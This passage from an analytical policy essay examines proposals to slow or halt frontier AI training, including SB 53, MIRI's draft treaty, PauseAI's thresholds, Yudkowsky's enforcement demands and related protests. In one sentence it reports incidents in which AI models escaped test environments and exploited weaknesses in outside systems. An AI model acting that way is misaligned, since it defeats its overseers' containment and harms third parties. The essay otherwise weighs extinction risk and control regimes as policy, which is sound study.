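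A company that failed the tests would fall behind while others continued, but if every company failed, frontier progress would stop until one passed. How much Amodei's plan differs from a conditional pause therefore depends on how hard the tests are.

Critics can also ask who would benefit from limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Small companies would be exempt from the rules until they caught up with the leaders, when they too would have to pay for tests and evaluators. Limits like these could protect the leaders from competition without stopping progress, which is a reason to have someone other than Amodei write them.

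*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management above a set amount of training compute. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Work below the threshold could continue without this oversight.

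How much limits would slow research depends heavily on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals for international rules and found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models that may pose systemic risks. OpenAI used roughly 10^21 operations to train GPT-2 in 2019, so strict rules starting there would reach many ordinary research projects. SB 53's threshold is 100,000 times higher than that, so the claim that limits would stifle the field is much weaker when applied to SB 53.

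Who bears the burden of proof may matter even more. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute says current tests can't certify a system as safe. If regulators have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, development continues by default. Some proposals would instead make developers show that their models are safe. A strict version would require evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce, so a pause meant to be temporary could last for many years.

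### Three projects under each limit

Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 10^18 operations. A start-up pays for access to an existing frontier model to build an app that summarises contracts. A large AI company plans to train a general-purpose model with 10^27 operations.

| Limit | Hospital classifier | Start-up's app | New frontier training run |
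|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in SB 53 | No change | No change | Goes ahead; the company publishes its safety plan and risk summaries |
| Testing and audits | No change | May wait longer for a stronger model | Goes ahead, unless the law makes passing a condition |
| Outside evaluators | No change | No change | Goes ahead while the evaluators watch |
| Pacing | No change | Keeps its current model; waits longer for the next | Starts later or moves more slowly |
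| Pause after a failed test | No change | Keeps its current model; gets no stronger one from that company during the pause | Stops until the company fixes the problem |

The classifier needs a hundred million times less computing than SB 53's threshold, and a thousand times less than even the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals. It can do only one job, so it isn't a general-purpose model either. Medical regulators would check it, as they do now. The start-up has trained no model, and if it fine-tuned somebody else's, SB 53 would cover it only if the start-up itself used more than 10^26 operations.

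The table leaves out one case in which the start-up could suffer. If California used the proposed emergency power to order a shutdown of the model the app runs on, the app would stop working that day.

The claim that AI safety advocates want to stop all AI is false. Their proposals would not restrict most AI projects, and most would let frontier training continue under conditions. But a critic can reply that the big advances won't come from the exempt projects. If general-purpose models are going to find the next cancer drugs, slowing a few training runs could delay a lot of progress, even if few companies are affected.

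### Investment and nuclear power

ITIF's Atkinson warned in 2015 that frightening talk erodes support for AI research, but investors have not reacted that way to Amodei. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei published his second essay, in which he announced delays to the company's own models. This is only one company on one morning, and shareholders may have hoped that the law would hold back Anthropic's rivals. But they evidently didn't expect the limits to ruin the business.

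The public's reaction could do more damage than investors'. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, has compared alarm about AI with the fear of nuclear power, which helped keep countries burning coal. The comparison is strong because that fear did so much harm. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. More reactors in place of coal plants would have prevented more. Countries could lose those benefits without banning reactors. Regulators added requirements after accidents, sometimes to plants already under construction, and costs rose. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also led American utilities to cancel orders.

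AI rules could grow in the same way. In about 14 months, California went from a disclosure law, SB 53, to proposals for shutdown powers and a cap on self-improvement. One opponent of SB 53 had correctly predicted that it would be only the beginning. But the governor's office said the change was a response to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Tightening rules because the danger has grown is different from tightening them out of fear, although politicians may find it hard to tell which they are doing.

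The nuclear example also supports some caution. Public confidence suffered badly after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so an industry that wants to avoid nuclear power's fate has good reason to prevent a comparable accident. Russell and Tegmark gave ITIF a similar argument about the "Flash Crash".

### What a year's delay could cost

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Amodei accepts much of the premise that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Yet he wants to slow down, so the disagreement is partly about how much safer the extra time would make AI.

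A rough sum shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would cost about 30 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. To break even, the delay must therefore cut the chance of extinction by at least

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent should accept the delay if it removes more than about a twenty-seventh of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should refuse, because even removing the risk entirely would not save enough lives.

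The result depends on counting only people now alive and treating every death as equally bad. It also assumes that AI would prevent half of all deaths as soon as it arrives, and that the delay would postpone all of this by a year. These last two assumptions probably overstate the harm of delay, because hospitals would keep using existing models in the meantime and new drugs would still need trials and distribution. Pinker's point that intelligence can't replace slow experiments in the physical world applies to cures as well as to catastrophes. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.07 percentage points.

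Counting years of life instead of lives also changes the answer, because many of the people who die in a given year are old. If preventing a death gave someone ten more years on average, while extinction took forty from each person, the break-even point would be about 0.1 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that the delay reduces the danger. If one country waited while another built the same system with less care, people could lose a year of cures and face the same danger or a greater one.

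Counting future generations changes the calculation far more. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support so many lives that every second of delay in getting there loses an enormous number of them. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, even a long delay loses only a small share of those potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people already alive.

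Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose a person has 40 years left but could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would increase that person's life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance of death, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

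But people can also wait. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, waiting a year would mean about 60 million more deaths, and the break-even point rises to about 0.7 percentage points. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work cuts the risk by more than that. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, it was best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei argues similarly that slowing down makes sense now, though he saw little point in it in 2023. Bostrom also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

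## Those who do want a halt

Critics are right that some AI safety advocates want to stop the training of frontier models, and a few would accept a halt lasting decades. But stopping frontier training is different from stopping all AI, and the advocates' texts show how far each would go.

### Six months, then no fixed date

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, made the best-known and mildest demand, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 31,000 people signed it. They wrote that they were not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, while researchers made existing models more accurate and reliable. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if companies wouldn't stop.

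A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Biotechnology then made huge progress. But the biologists faced much less commercial pressure than AI companies do, and no leading AI company paused.

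A critic could reasonably suspect that the six-month pause would have lasted much longer. The signatories wanted safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and current tests still can't show that a system is that safe. But the signatories didn't ask companies to stay paused until their systems met that standard.

The institute's next big demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and its website now lists 134,015 signatures.

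Many signatories are keen on other kinds of AI. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore says that people should "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". Russell understates the demand when he says there that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories asked for a "prohibition", and their second condition isn't about safety, since the public could reject a perfectly safe superintelligence to protect jobs.

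The statement is also vague about what would have to stop now. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so one signatory might want to halt all frontier training today while another would let it continue for years.

### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

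Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI that researchers train only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not train it on internet text or let it become able to talk or plan. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would probably qualify. But Yudkowsky said he would drop the exception if it complicated the moratorium at all. He likes most technology, including medical technology, but he was prepared to lose some of it to get the moratorium.

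His demands for enforcement caused the most anger. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war. Two days later, he added notes denying that he had proposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He explained that the signatories should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

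Yudkowsky admitted that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it never signed would be extraordinary. He cited as precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack, which makes it an awkward precedent for someone who stresses lawful force.

Whether the risk of nuclear war is worth taking depends on how likely the data centre is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built there would almost certainly do so, so even a considerable risk of a war that killed billions could be worth taking. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and that any single data centre adds only a little to that chance, should refuse to risk the war.

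He restated his position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. He asked countries to collect the specialised chips that train and run large models in a limited number of data centres, under international supervision. This proposal is milder than the 2023 version in that companies could keep running some large models on those chips.

### A treaty with numbers

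Four of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that shows what a prohibition on superintelligence might involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China start the agreement and other countries join. Members would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work. Smaller runs would need no approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training after a model's main run.

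To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

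The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and inspectors can't watch every home. So members would control or ban research into much more efficient training of general-purpose models, and into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the ban last. This part of the treaty fits the accusation best, because it would stop people from pursuing and sharing certain ideas as well as building certain machines.

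The limit on training is very low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023:

(2 × 10^25) ÷ 10^24 = 20.

The treaty would therefore forbid anyone to repeat that training run, or do one even a tenth as large. But if the computing needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, it falls to a twentieth in about 2.7 years, so a developer today might be able to match GPT-4 within the limit, if the inspectors approved the run and the methods.

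People could still use existing models, and companies could keep developing AI for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and industrial automation. The hospital's pneumonia classifier would stay far below the level that needs monitoring. The start-up could keep summarising contracts with an existing model, but the large company couldn't begin its training run.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would deprive people of some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end America's lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the halt might need to last for decades. They suggest conditions for ending it, including several years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Countries could punish violations with sanctions and,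 as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

The treaty might also be impossible to get. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes the same objection to even a limited slowdown, arguing that geopolitics is removing the chance of an agreement. But it concedes that "few credible voices want to freeze all AI everywhere and forever". So a critic can think a pause is hopeless without thinking its supporters are Luddites.

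### PauseAI

PauseAI is the best-known protest group that wants a halt. According to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It relies heavily on volunteers and reports spending less than $600,000 in total over three years, with activities in more than 15 countries. That is very little for a group in what Sacks called a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", although other AI safety groups have far more money.

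In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would forbid training general systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless developers could guarantee their safety. The ban would cover any model that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or took more than 10^25 operations to train. It would also cover any model that developers expected to outperform GPT-4. In the next version, PauseAI (2025) replaced the expected-performance test with a score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects. An international agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, perhaps for any model with more than a billion parameters.

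Training could resume once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group's charter states that the group is "not anti-technology" and doesn't want AI development to stop permanently (PauseAI Global, 2026). But its 2025 proposal accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train these systems. Under the proposal's April 2026 version, a sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of even "a safe superhuman AI system" (PauseAI, 2026).

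PauseAI's long-term ideas include having governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing improvements in computer hardware. In 2025 its examples of such hardware included photonic chips, which compute with light, and quantum computers. These technologies have many uses outside AI, so the hardware proposal is an exception to the claim that safety advocates would leave other technologies alone.

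PauseAI is friendlier to AI than its demands might suggest. Its *FAQ* describes most members as techno-optimists, and many as gadget lovers who are involved in AI development. It cites no survey, so this may be only the organisers' impression. The group's use of AI is better evidence that it doesn't hate the technology. PauseAI has used AI models to translate and improve its website, and its list of values includes "Using AI is ok" and a warning against "purity spirals about being against AI".

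The FAQ also claims that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal". One way to test this is to ask whether a developer could legally repeat past training runs. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, is a useful example because it used less computing than GPT-4 but scored about 91 percent on the MMLU benchmark.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Could someone train it again under the MIRI treaty? | Under PauseAI's 2025 proposal? |
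|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital X-ray classifier | 10^18 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10^23 | Only with approval | Only with approval |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 4 × 10^24 | No | No, because of its test score |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | No | No, because of its compute |
| New frontier model | 10^27 | No | No |

PauseAI's limit on compute would catch GPT-4 itself, even though the group described its aim in 2024 as stopping systems more powerful than GPT-4.

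PauseAI's claim is still true if "AI" includes every spam filter, image classifier and recommendation system. But most people now use the word to mean the leading chatbots, which as of late 2026 are all far more capable than GPT-4. People could probably keep using these chatbots, because the pause applies to training, although the proposal doesn't specify whether the agency would apply its tests for dangerous abilities to models already in use. Companies could not train replacements. The fixed test score also becomes stricter in practice every year, as smaller and cheaper models reach it.

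The claim was much closer to the truth when GPT-4 was new. The FAQ seems to date from then, since one of its questions is whether GPT-4 will kill everyone. Today PauseAI could accurately say that nearly all existing AI could stay in use, but that nobody could train the leading general-purpose models again.

### Who joins the marches

A group with a narrow demand can still attract people who dislike AI in general. On 20 October 2026 activists held a national walkout in the United States to "Freeze AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners worried about AI risk, such as Stop the AI Race, as well as the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and National Nurses United, a union. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. PauseAI isn't on the list of partners, but it's trying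 to build a mass movement for a similar demand and could attract many of the same people.

PauseAI held a rally in London on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at about 1,000, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* puts it in the hundreds. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led a "March Against The Machines" in the city, partly over the environmental effects of data centres. An onlooker at both could easily have taken them for one movement.

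PauseAI replies that its members can have different worries as long as they support a pause. It welcomes people who fear extinction, cyberattacks or damage to democracy, and it keeps out of party politics. Most successful movements include people with different motives, and a nurse who worries about her patients can support a halt without sharing Yudkowsky's theory of superintelligence.

This works well for starting a pause but less well for ending one. If researchers solved the safety problem, PauseAI's founders would have a reason to let training resume, but an illustrator who had lost work to image generators would not, and neither would a climate activist who objected to the electricity use. If such people were most of the movement, its leaders might find it hard to call off the campaign. PauseAI has already adopted one demand that could appeal to artists, a ban on training with copyrighted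 material, which it recommends partly because the ban would slow progress towards superintelligence.

This kind of drift has happened before. Greenpeace began in 1971 as a protest against American nuclear weapons tests and later also campaigned against nuclear power. PauseAI's rule about using AI may help it avoid a similar drift, but the rule doesn't bind its allies. So far the evidence shows that these groups recruit from overlapping crowds, but it doesn't show that PauseAI has given up its narrower aim.

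### Protest and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

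The suspect had a slight connection to PauseAI. The group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no role in the group and attended no events, and it banned him after the attack. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the same day, and *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) urged the police to hold those responsible to account.

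Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered PauseAI together with Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone associated with Stop AI. Activists who knew him alerted the companies' security teams, and PauseAI's American branch condemned the threat.

These cases are serious but few. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. By November, extremism researchers were warning in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) about hostility to technology in general, which is much broader than a demand to pause frontier training.

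It is harder to say whether peaceful advocates encourage violence by predicting that everyone will die. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the engineer John Alioto argued that they do. He called Yudkowsky's line about destroying a data centre violent rhetoric that had helped to create the current situation. Shapira replied that advocates do act as though extinction is an urgent danger but do not call for lawless violence. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction, arguing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, but that governments using force under publicly announced rules are very different from a man with a firebomb.

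That distinction answers the charge that Yudkowsky called for attacks by individuals. His warnings may still affect unstable readers, since someone who believes that a company is about to kill his family may not wait for a treaty. But any warning about a terrible danger carries that risk, even an accurate one. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous alone than in a peaceful movement where others urge restraint. Its handling of the suspect only weakly supports this argument. Moderators noticed and warned him, but he had been on the server for about two years and, if the charges are true, the warning didn't stop him.
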